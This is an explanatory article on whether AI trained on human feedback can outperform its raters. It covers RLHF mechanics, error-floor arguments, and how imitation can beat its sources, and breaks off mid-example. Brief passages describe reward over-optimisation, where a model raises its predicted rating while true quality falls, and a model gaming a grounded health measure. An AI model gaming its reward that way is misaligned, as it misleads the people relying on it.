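# Can AI trained on human feedback become smarter than its raters, and is intelligence one scale or many?

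## How AI systems learn from people, and what "smarter than the raters" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. The developer pays or asks people, called raters, to compare two or more answers to the same request, and records which one they prefer. It then adjusts the model until the model tends to give answers that raters would pick. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Large AI companies still collect such preferences in 2026, alongside other kinds of training data.

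People's judgments supply the target in training, which raises the question of whether a system can become much more capable than its raters. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capable". Capability may be a single scale, with a system either above or below its raters. Or humans and AI systems may have different strengths across many separate abilities, so a system could be far ahead of its raters at one thing and behind them at another. This section explains what a model learns from people and what would count as being smarter than them.

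### Three training signals

A demonstration is an example of a person doing the task, which the model learns to imitate. A rating is a person's judgment of the model's answer. A verifiable reward comes from a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests.

A chess program can learn in all three ways. It can copy the moves in a grandmaster's recorded games, it can propose two moves and learn from the grandmaster's opinion of which is better, or it can play the game out and learn from the result. Copying requires a person who can find good moves, while learning from opinions requires only someone who can recognise them. Learning from results requires no chess skill from anyone, as long as someone has written down the rules.

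Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains that moving from demonstrations to ratings changes the model's goal from writing responses as people do to writing responses that people rate highly. The two goals may coincide in some domains, but they differ wherever people can recognise quality that they cannot produce. Cunningham points out that programs that learn a game by playing against themselves do not rely on imitation at all, because they observe directly whether they have won.

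### RLHF step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, sets out the procedure in detail and is the standard public description of it. Developers have changed the procedure a good deal since then, so the numbers below are historical, but its parts are still recognisable.

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the developer trains a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model learns to imitate the people who wrote the text. It learns most of what it knows at this stage, before any rater has seen an answer. But predicting how a web page continues is a different objective from doing what a user wants.

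**Demonstrations.** Contractors then wrote good responses to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In Cunningham's view, this step shifts the model towards predicting what one group would write, paid raters who are mostly not experts, so it may make less use of the niche knowledge that specialists left in the pretraining text.

**Comparisons.** For a further set of 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The raters had to infer what the user wanted from the written request alone, and OpenAI asked them to skip very unclear requests. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

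**The reward model.** Raters are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a second model to predict their choices. It took the model trained on demonstrations, removed the final layer that picks the next token, and trained what was left to output a single number, the score, for any request and answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *RENEW* (2026), a recent paper on preference learning, traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

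P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and A has a 73% chance of winning. With a difference of 3 the chance is 95%, and with no difference it is 50%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an equivalent version in which every item has a positive "strength" p, and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Setting p equal to e^r turns one version into the other.

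Training lowers a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

The score in this formula measures how likely raters are to prefer an answer, so truth affects it only as far as raters respond to it. If 73% of them prefer a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the higher score. Only differences between scores count, so the scale has no natural zero and no top. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged 0, but the formula allows an answer to score well above that.

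In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers about 31,000 prompts for which OpenAI collected no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model is now learning from a prediction of how people would have judged its answers.

A prediction can go wrong on answers unlike those it was fitted to, so OpenAI charged the model for drifting. The quantity that it maximises for each answer is

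score − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

where the starting model is the one trained on demonstrations and β sets the price of drift. Suppose β is 0.1 (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the new model has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23, and the answer has to score at least that much better to be worth the move. This is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. OpenAI's stated purpose for it was to limit over-optimisation, in which a model raises its predicted rating while the true quality falls.

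A developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, use them to train a new reward model, and repeat the process. OpenAI did a little of this, though most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training had mostly made the small model better at following instructions, and the raters' preference doesn't mean it knew more than the large one. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI had to mix pretraining text back in to recover most of the loss. Ratings and ability therefore need to be measured separately.

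Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely learned the quirks of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, against 72.4% on the raters who had supplied the training data. This suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences that raters share, but they would learn a mistake that most raters share just as easily.

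### Who the raters are, and how much they still matter

The InstructGPT raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text, not people who knew medicine or law.

In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) interviewed Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades chatbots' medical answers through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's experts grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that they draw up after consulting others in their field. Chiao told Gold that the model sometimes gives answers she would not have thought of. When an answer seems misleading or unsafe to her, she writes a better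 one, so she is a demonstrator as well as a rater.

Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and offers dermatologists as much as $250 an hour. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. But a credential does not guarantee careful judgment. Mercor's spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. One contractor, who spoke under a false name for bianet's *Humans in the machine*, said that the client on her project had sharply cut the time for each task, and that she and her colleagues lost their pay for any task that ran over. This is one person's account, but it gives a reason to doubt the common assumption that a rating shows the best the rater could do.

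Developers still use human ratings, according to their own publications, but they are vague about how much the ratings count. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and capability document that accompanies a release), Anthropic says that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the same model, includes preference data for reinforcement learning in its description of the training text. It also lists feedback that users send through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and synthetic data, which other AI models generated.

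OpenAI's descriptions are broader. In 2025, OpenAI listed among GPT-5's training data information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which covers both demonstrations and ratings. It used the same wording for GPT-5.6 in 2026. For its current flagship, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who helped create examples of real office work, and synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It does not specify whether the reward comes from raters, automatic checks or other models.

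For its V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, each by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and then merged their skills into a single model. Kili Technology, a data-labelling firm with a commercial interest in the subject, reports that for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the single-number reward model described above with a "generative" one. Kili says this reduced the need for large-scale human annotation, though DeepSeek still needed evaluation data built around rubrics.

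Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's training summary gives the share of learning that comes from human ratings, so it would be rash to claim either that today's systems are essentially products of RLHF or that they no longer depend much on raters. Human feedback is one part of their training, alongside pretraining and training on checked results. Training on checked results could also take them beyond human level.

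### Four grades of superhuman performance

Suppose a system and a group of people answer the same set of questions. Cunningham distinguishes four grades of beating the people, each of which compares the system's average squared error with a different human standard. Here a is the correct answer to a question, s is the system's answer, hᵢ is person i's answer, and E is the average over all the questions.

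- Weak: the system does at least as well as the average person. E[(a − s)²] is no greater than the average over people of E[(a − hᵢ)²].
- Medium: the system does at least as well as the group's averaged answer. E[(a − s)²] ≤ E[(a − h̄)²], where h̄ is the mean of the people's answers to each question.
- Strong: the system does at least as well as the best single person. E[(a − s)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²].
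- Super-strong: the system does at least as well as whichever person comes closest on each question. E[(a − s)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²].

The super-strong standard is in effect a team with a perfect manager, who always knows which member to ask. No real team has one.

An invented example shows how the grades differ. Three people and a system each estimate three quantities, and the table shows how much too high or too low each estimate is.

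| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | +9 | −9 | +3 | 57 |
| Person B | −9 | 0 | +6 | 39 |
| Person C | 0 | +9 | +9 | 54 |
| Averaged answer | 0 | 0 | +6 | 12 |
| Closest person each time | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| System | +4 | −4 | +4 | 16 |

The system's mean squared error is 16. It passes the weak grade because the three people's errors average 50, and the strong grade because the best individual, B, has an error of 39. It fails the medium grade because the average of the three people's answers has an error of 12, and it is far from the error of 3 that the super-strong grade requires. The system is therefore more accurate than every person in the group, but the group would do better to ignore it and average their guesses.

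Averaging does well here because people's mistakes on the first two questions point in opposite directions and cancel. On the third question they all guess too high, and averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. On that question alone, the system's squared error is still 16, which now beats the averaged answer (36) but loses to the best person (A, with 9). This is why, as Cunningham notes, nobody can rank the medium and strong grades against each other. The "super-strong" grade is not always the hardest to reach either. If two people miss by +3 and −3, their average is exactly right, but even the closest individual answer is off by 3.

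Who is in the group also matters. Adding a person can make the strong and super-strong standards harder to meet but never easier, so a system that outperforms 40 generalists from a freelancing site may no longer meet them if a dermatologist joins the group. "Smarter than its raters" is therefore a more modest claim than "smarter than any human", and how much more modest depends on whom the developer hired.

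For some tasks, a system cannot reach the higher grades by definition. A sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean, and a social media company may define a breach of its rules as whatever most of its moderators call one. In these cases the human verdict is the correct answer, so a system can match it but cannot improve on it. Cunningham also warns that many benchmarks for recognising objects in photographs use human labels as the answer key, so a system that noticed a dog the labellers had missed would lose a mark.

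All four grades depend on which questions are included. Cunningham allows the average to cover every possible question or a chosen subset, and in the table, removing two of the three questions reversed two of the verdicts. It also changed which person was most accurate, from B over all three questions to A on the third alone. The choice of questions would hardly matter if doing well on one kind reliably went with doing well on every other kind. But if abilities vary separately, a system can be super-strong on one set of questions and fail the weak grade on another, so we can't say whether it is smarter than its raters without first deciding which questions to count and how much weight to give each.

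## The argument that raters limit what a model can learn

If raters decide which answers earn a reward, it is natural to think that a model can't learn more than they know. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All the model's information about the right answer comes through human judgement.
2. Human judgement loses some of that information.
3. No learner can recover information that never reached it.
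4. Therefore the model cannot become more capable than its raters.

Premise 3 is based on a theorem. But premise 1 poorly describes how developers train models today, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true.

### What a rating leaves out

The case for premise 1 comes from the last stage of RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that once a developer has built the reward model, the optimisation relies on it alone. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what raters tend to like (quoted in Willison, 2024).

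Ratings also carry very little information. One bit is the information you get from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A reward that is always 0 or 1 therefore carries at most one bit, as *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on teaching models to reason, points out. Two long solutions with different mistakes can both earn 0, and the 0 doesn't show where either went wrong. A choice between two answers also carries at most one bit, and less if the rater is fallible. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, someone who answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly supplies about 0.28 bits per answer.

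Premise 3 rests on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a report cannot add information about the event behind it. Suppose one person rolls a die and tells a second person only whether the number is odd or even. The second person can then guess the number correctly one time in three, instead of one time in six. A mathematician or a supercomputer given the same report could do no better, because each report fits three equally likely numbers.

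In symbols, let Y be the right answer, S the human judgements and Θ (theta) the trained model, and suppose that Θ depends on Y only through S. Then

I(Y; Θ) ≤ I(Y; S)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which learning B reduces your uncertainty about A. In the die example, the number is worth 2.58 bits and the report 1 bit, so nothing that anyone computes from the report can be worth more than 1.

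S stands for all the raters' judgements the model learns from. The inequality limits the model to what those judgements jointly reveal, which may be much more than any one rater knows.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, a preprint by an independent researcher, turns the inequality into a minimum error rate. In Cao's model, a person first forms a judgement and then expresses it, and either step can be the bottleneck. Say there are M equally likely things that the person might want, and the feedback carries C bits about which one it is. In the simplest case, where an answer is either right or wrong,

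error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ M is 10. If the feedback carries 4 bits about each target, any learner gets at least half the cases wrong. Cao concludes that "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". This is true as long as the feedback reveals a fixed amount about each target. Feedback on more targets won't change that amount, but a second rater's feedback on the same target can, if that rater makes different mistakes.

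### A theorem about permanent error

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) tries to prove that human supervision leaves errors that no amount of data or computing power can remove. The paper is a preprint with a single author, who works in quantitative finance and is a doctoral student in computer science.

The proof concerns a "supervision channel", which is any process that turns a question and its true answer into the signal a model is trained on. The signal can be a label, a ranking, a demonstration or curated text. Rodriguez Dominguez describes three ways the signal can depart from the truth. It can contain random noise, reflect systematic preferences (raters might favour long answers, for example), or lose information through compression, as when people give the same grade to answers that differ.

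The theorem is about excess error, which is how much worse a model does on the true answers than the best available model would. It rests on three assumptions:

- All information about the true answers comes through the human channel.
- Training works, so that with unlimited data the model reaches the best possible fit to the human labels.
- The best fit to the human labels is not the best fit to the truth. It does worse on the truth by at least some amount γ (gamma), which is greater than zero.

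It follows that, even with unlimited data, the model's excess error does not fall below γ.

The proof takes a few lines. Training brings the model to the best fit to the human labels, and that fit is at least γ worse than the best possible fit to the truth, so the model is too. The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because if the best fit to human labels is wrong, a model that fits them perfectly will also be wrong. The proof doesn't use the assumption that all information comes through people.

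If raters' mistakes cancel out, as on the first two questions in the earlier table of estimates, the model that best fits their answers by squared error learns the right answer, and there is no floor. But if the true answer is 10, half the raters say 11 and half say 15, the model learns 13, and its squared error stays at 9 however many more raters answer in the same way. Rodriguez Dominguez lists random noise as one of the three parts of the floor, but noise that averages to zero doesn't create a floor when the model minimises squared error.

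The preprint also derives floors in six mathematical frameworks, which Rodriguez Dominguez presents as independent routes to the same limit. At least two assume the gap again in different notation. Another, about RLHF, is false as stated. According to it, training will always pick a behaviour worse than the best if raters' bias varies between behaviours. But if raters exaggerate every difference in quality by half, their bias varies between behaviours and the best behaviour still ranks highest.

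The experiments don't establish an error floor either. In one, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset and tested them on 300 more. With human labels alone, the models picked the preferred answer 40% to 44% of the time. Mixing in a score from a small language model raised this to 44% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. In a further test with more data, the largest reward model's accuracy rose at every step, from 35% with 2,000 pairs to 46% with 16,000, so there was no sign of a limit that more labels couldn't overcome.

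The result was clearer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the human-only score identified the correct one 69.6% of the time. When Rodriguez Dominguez added a second signal showing whether the final answer was right, accuracy rose to 98.3% with equal weight on the two signals and to 100% with more weight on the second. But the second signal was in effect the answer key, so it was almost certain to identify the correct solution. In a similar test on programming problems, the "human" signal came from a model of style, not from people who had checked whether the code worked. None of the experiments measured how often the raters were right, so they can't show whether a model can outdo its raters.

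### Judging an action before its results are in

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human feedback usually limits a model's performance when people judge its output before seeing the results. For example, an expert typically rates a model's advice before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and write that it "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance".

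A health assistant might suggest an unusual sleep routine that would help the user, and a rater might give it a low score because they think it is a bad idea. Training would then make the assistant less likely to suggest the routine, because the score doesn't account for the benefit to the user. If the reward were based on the user's hours of sleep and resting heart rate, the routine would score well whatever the rater thought of it.

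Silver and Sutton call signals of this second kind "grounded rewards", and people can supply them too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe without tasting the cake does not.

The argument's strength depends on what raters fail to recognise. People often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves. If one rater in ten undervalues a strategy, the other nine can outvote that rater. But if most raters undervalue it, the model loses the strategy in training, and hiring more raters of the same kind won't bring it back. The word "usually" allows for the first two cases.

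Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a startup, Ineffable Intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), he was known as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents and argued that it was the only way to build AI that could surpass human knowledge. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, so the dispute is over where the reward should come from.

Grounded rewards can also fail, because a measurement can be a poor stand-in for what people want. A model rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might do so in ways that don't help the user. The reply *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts much of the forecast about reinforcement learning, but strongly disputes the suggestion that anyone already knows how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust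 which measurements count, so human judgement would still help set the goal.

### A floor on errors is not a limit at human level

Even if people supply every label, it doesn't follow that a model can't outdo its raters. Suppose raters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On 900 of them, each rater is right 80% of the time, and the raters make their mistakes independently of one another. On the other 100, everyone gives the same wrong answer. Each rater then gets 720 of the 1,000 questions right, or 72%.

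If a model is trained to give the consensus answer, and each question has enough raters for the majority to be right on nearly all of the 900, the model scores 90%.

All three premises hold in this example. The model learned only from raters, the raters' judgements lost information, and the model never found the 100 missing answers. It also has an error floor, because more ratings of the same kind will still leave it wrong on 10% of the questions. But it beats each of its raters by 18 percentage points. The error-floor theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the model's error relative to the truth, not relative to the raters.

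How far the model can get ahead depends on how the raters' mistakes divide between independent and shared errors. The raters in each row below are equally accurate as individuals:

| Questions that all raters get wrong | Each rater's accuracy on the rest | Each rater's score | Score of a model that learns the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| 100 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 280 | 100% | 72% | 72% |

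Only the raters in the bottom row limit the model to their own level, because none of their errors are independent and so a consensus cannot remove them. A developer who tested raters one at a time could not tell the three groups apart.

Comparing raters with each other helps only a little in finding their mistakes. The InstructGPT raters often disagreed, but some of their disagreements may have been matters of taste. Their rate of agreement also doesn't measure how often they were wrong when they agreed.

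### Information that doesn't come from raters

Premise 1, that everything the model knows about the right answer comes through human judgement, is false for current systems if "human judgement" means the raters' judgement. A strict ranking of nine answers has 362,880 possible outcomes, so it carries at most about 18.5 bits. Even if each of the roughly 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT had covered nine answers, together they would have carried at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. That is too little to teach a model chemistry, law and French. The model's knowledge of such subjects came mostly from pretraining.

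People wrote most of the pretraining text too, and Rodriguez Dominguez counts curated text as part of the human channel. This makes the premise more plausible but changes the conclusion, because the limit would then come from everyone whose writing is in the training data, including specialists who would never take a rating job. The text also contains instrument readings and experimental results, which report facts about the world that don't depend on a rater's opinion.

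Tools and experiments can supply still more information. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that the floor falls when training includes information about the truth that human judgement lacks, such as the result of running a program or looking up a document. If that information is enough to settle the answer, the floor disappears. On this analysis, labels from another model can reduce noise but add no fundamentally new information. The preprint therefore doesn't imply a permanent floor for a coding model that learns from whether its programs work.

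A model can also work things out from information it already has, which complicates the premise that lost information can't be recovered. The data-processing inequality counts information as present even if nobody could extract it in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans that is usable only after decryption. The paper concludes that computation can "create usable information" and that this invalidates the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, gives a more careful account, in which processing makes existing information easier to use but doesn't create any, so the inequality still holds.

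*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, given only the rules. In principle, the rules already determine the best move in every position, so by the standard measures the program gained almost no information from self-play, even though it became superhuman at these games.

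Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, of the structure that a learner with limited computing time can find in data. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within the time limit, counting both the program's length and whatever it leaves unexplained. Epiplexity is the length of that program, and the remainder counts as randomness. Unlike the standard measures, epiplexity can grow when a computer only transforms data it already has. Higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the new structure will be useful for any particular task.

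A model may be able to recover what its raters missed if the answer follows from something else it has learned. If a rater misjudges a chess position, a model that knows the rules can still work out the right move, although training on the rater's verdict may push it towards the wrong one. Calculation is less useful for predicting whether an untested drug works if existing knowledge doesn't settle the question.

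### Errors that more ratings cannot remove

A narrower version of the argument holds. If a model learns about a question only from raters, more ratings can't reveal differences that none of the raters can see, and they can't remove mistakes that most of the raters share.

Rodriguez Dominguez gives a precise result for differences that raters cannot detect. Suppose that either of two answers may be right, and that raters respond in exactly the same way whichever it is. If the first answer is right in 70% of such cases, the best a learner can do is always choose it, and it will be wrong 30% of the time. For example, two bridge designs might look equally sound on paper to every engineer, although one has a hidden flaw. A million more opinions would not help identify the flawed design. The result holds only if the raters' responses do not depend at all on which answer is right. If engineers are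 even slightly more likely to approve the sound design, a large number of independent opinions can reveal which one it is.

When raters share errors, their ratings may still contain the information needed to correct them. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the raters are unanimous on the 100 that they get wrong and split about 80 to 20 on the rest. Anyone who knew this could reverse the unanimous verdicts and score 100%, so the data-processing inequality doesn't rule out a perfect score. But training rewards the model for agreeing with the raters, and nothing in the ratings shows that a unanimous verdict is wrong. In real data it usually wouldn't be, because people are also unanimous about easy questions that they get right.

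The developer or the model needs evidence from outside the raters to find out which of their shared verdicts are wrong. Silver and Sutton imagine training a model on the reasoning and expert answers of earlier periods. A model trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by the spirits in things, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. More opinions from people of the same period would mostly have repeated the same assumptions. People moved beyond those assumptions by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds when the results didn't match the predictions.

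## How a model can outdo the people it imitates

Copying many people can make a model more accurate than any of them, as the example of the 1,000 questions showed. Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, so its accuracy is the sum of the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct answers:

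P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.92

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. Each judge gets 30% of questions wrong, but the majority gets only 8% wrong. With 101 such judges, the majority would hardly ever be wrong.

The result changes if the judges tend to go wrong on the same questions. Say 60% of the questions are easy, and each judge gets those right 90% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each judge gets those right only 40% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of eleven is now right 69.8% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge. With 101 judges the figure drops to about 61%. The majority of a bigger group is more likely to choose the answer that judges tend to give, and on misleading questions that answer is wrong.

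### Chess models that beat their sources

A model trained to imitate people learns a probability for each possible answer rather than automatically choosing the majority's answer. If 70% of people say yes, a perfect imitator gives "yes" a probability of 70%. If it picks its answer at random according to those probabilities, it is right as often as the people it copied are on average. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that when every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, such a model's expected score can't exceed the best expert's, because it is the average of all the experts' scores.

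To do better, the model has to favour its most likely answers. Developers control this with a setting called the temperature, τ (tau). The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0.1 the top move gets 99.9%. At temperatures close to zero, the model nearly always gives the answer that the largest share of its sources would have given, as if they had voted.

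Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" as a model scoring higher than the best single expert who contributed to its training data, much like Cunningham's "strong" grade. They prove that a model can do this at a low enough temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its most likely answer. They also describe two cases that meet this condition.

In one example, the data come from a single player who knows the best move but plays at random 40% of the time. With 30 legal moves, the player chooses the best one about 61% of the time and each of the others about 1% of the time. A low-temperature copy of this player always plays the best move.

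In the other case, the model imitates several specialists. Imagine ten players, each perfect in a different tenth of all positions and guessing among 30 moves everywhere else. Averaged across the players, the best move in any position gets 13% of the probability and every other move gets 3%. Each player finds the best move 13% of the time, while the low-temperature model finds it every time.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The networks were given each game as text listing the moves and the result, without a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

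At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. On this kind of scale, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95% against the weaker player. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat its cap, as the theory predicts.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the 1,000 model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 23% to 30%. These results fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that these mistakes vary from player to player.

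The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 is roughly a 1,500 player with random mistakes added, but that a 1,500 player is not a 2,000 player with random mistakes added. If so, better players share more of their weaknesses, and a vote among them would remove fewer mistakes. In support, they found that in positions that came up more than 100 times, people's moves varied less as the rating cap rose. But these positions are mostly openings and endgames, and there are only three models to compare. A network of this size that plays without seeing the board may also struggle to get much beyond 1,500.

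Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. But they caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Favouring the likeliest whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, so a low temperature favours the most likely next token, which may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of opening a proof with algebra, spread evenly over ten proofs, and a 40% chance of opening with geometry, nearly all of it on one proof. A low temperature favours opening with algebra, even though each algebra proof has a 6% chance and the geometry proof has nearly 40%. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) stresses this difference between sharpening the choice of each token and sharpening the choice of a complete response.

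*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduced a sampling method that favours complete answers to which the model assigns a high probability. The method needs no further training and no outside signal of which answers are right, yet it matched and sometimes beat a leading method of reinforcement learning for reasoning. This suggests that some models can already solve problems that they usually get wrong under ordinary sampling.

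*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that sharpening helps only if the model is already reasonably good at the task. On a set of mathematics problems, a weaker model scored 43.6% with the more faithful version of the method and 46.6% with a rougher one. Generating several answers and selecting one often worked as well as sharpening or better.

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, training the model to agree with itself can make the mistake permanent. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses a model that answers the same question many times and is rewarded for matching its own majority answer. If a wrong answer starts with at least 75% of the probability and the model produces 32 answers per round, that answer has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most likely for ten rounds. The calculation covers one question in isolation. When a model trains on many questions,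 what it learns from the others could still correct the answer.

### When the people who know are the ones who write

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo the people it imitates. In skill denoising, individual people's mistakes cancel out. In skill selection, the model learns each subject from the people who know it. In skill generalisation, it combines their knowledge to answer a question that none of them could answer.

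The researchers tested all three in an invented world. They began with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who founded a company or where a person was born, and gave everything in it a fictional name so no model could have read about it. Simulated experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. They trained language models on these paragraphs and asked the models to complete the facts.

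In the denoising experiment, each expert had the right answer for only 20% of the facts and random wrong answers for the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. This works because about 20 experts agree on the true answer for each fact, while the other 80 spread their answers across many false ones. At a temperature of 1, models did little better than a single expert.

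Real people often share the same misconceptions, and then a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Suppose nine people hold the same false belief about a medicine and a pharmacist knows the truth. If each of the nine writes about it once and the pharmacist writes about it 20 times, 20 of the 29 texts are right even though nine of the ten people are wrong. A model that imitates the texts will therefore favour the true answer.

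For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that an imitator can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r_a and r_b are their scores on a question, g_a and g_b are the chances that each of them is the one who answers it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, whoever is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. Take a lawyer who is right 90% of the time about law and 30% about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the reverse scores. Each is right 60% of the time over an equal mix of questions. If they write equally often about both subjects, the imitator is also right 60% of the time. If each subject's specialist writes 90% of the texts on it, the imitator is right 84% of the time, even without a low temperature.

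In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 areas and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of it. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, an expert wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up from areas they knew nothing about.

Cunningham gives a more realistic case, in which a children's radiologist labels children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels animals' scans. A model trained on both sets of labels could outperform either radiologist across all the scans. Cunningham also points out that specialisation fails when the people who write most about a subject are the least accurate, as may be true of conspiracy theories and some partisan issues. A model that imitates them would then do worse than the average person.

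### Answering a question that nobody could answer

Cunningham shows how a model can use two people's knowledge to answer a question that neither could. In his setup, a question is a list of 1s and −1s, and the answer is the sum of hidden weights, each multiplied by its entry in the list. If the weights are 5, 2 and 1, the question (1, 1, 1) has the answer 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, and (1, −1, 1) has the answer 5 − 2 + 1 = 4.

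Ana sees the answers to these two questions. Changing the sign of the second weight lowered the total by 4, so she can work out that this weight is 2 and that the other two add up to 6, but not how the 6 divides between them. Ben sees the answers to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), which are 8 and 6, so he can work out that the third weight is 1 and that the first two add up to 7.

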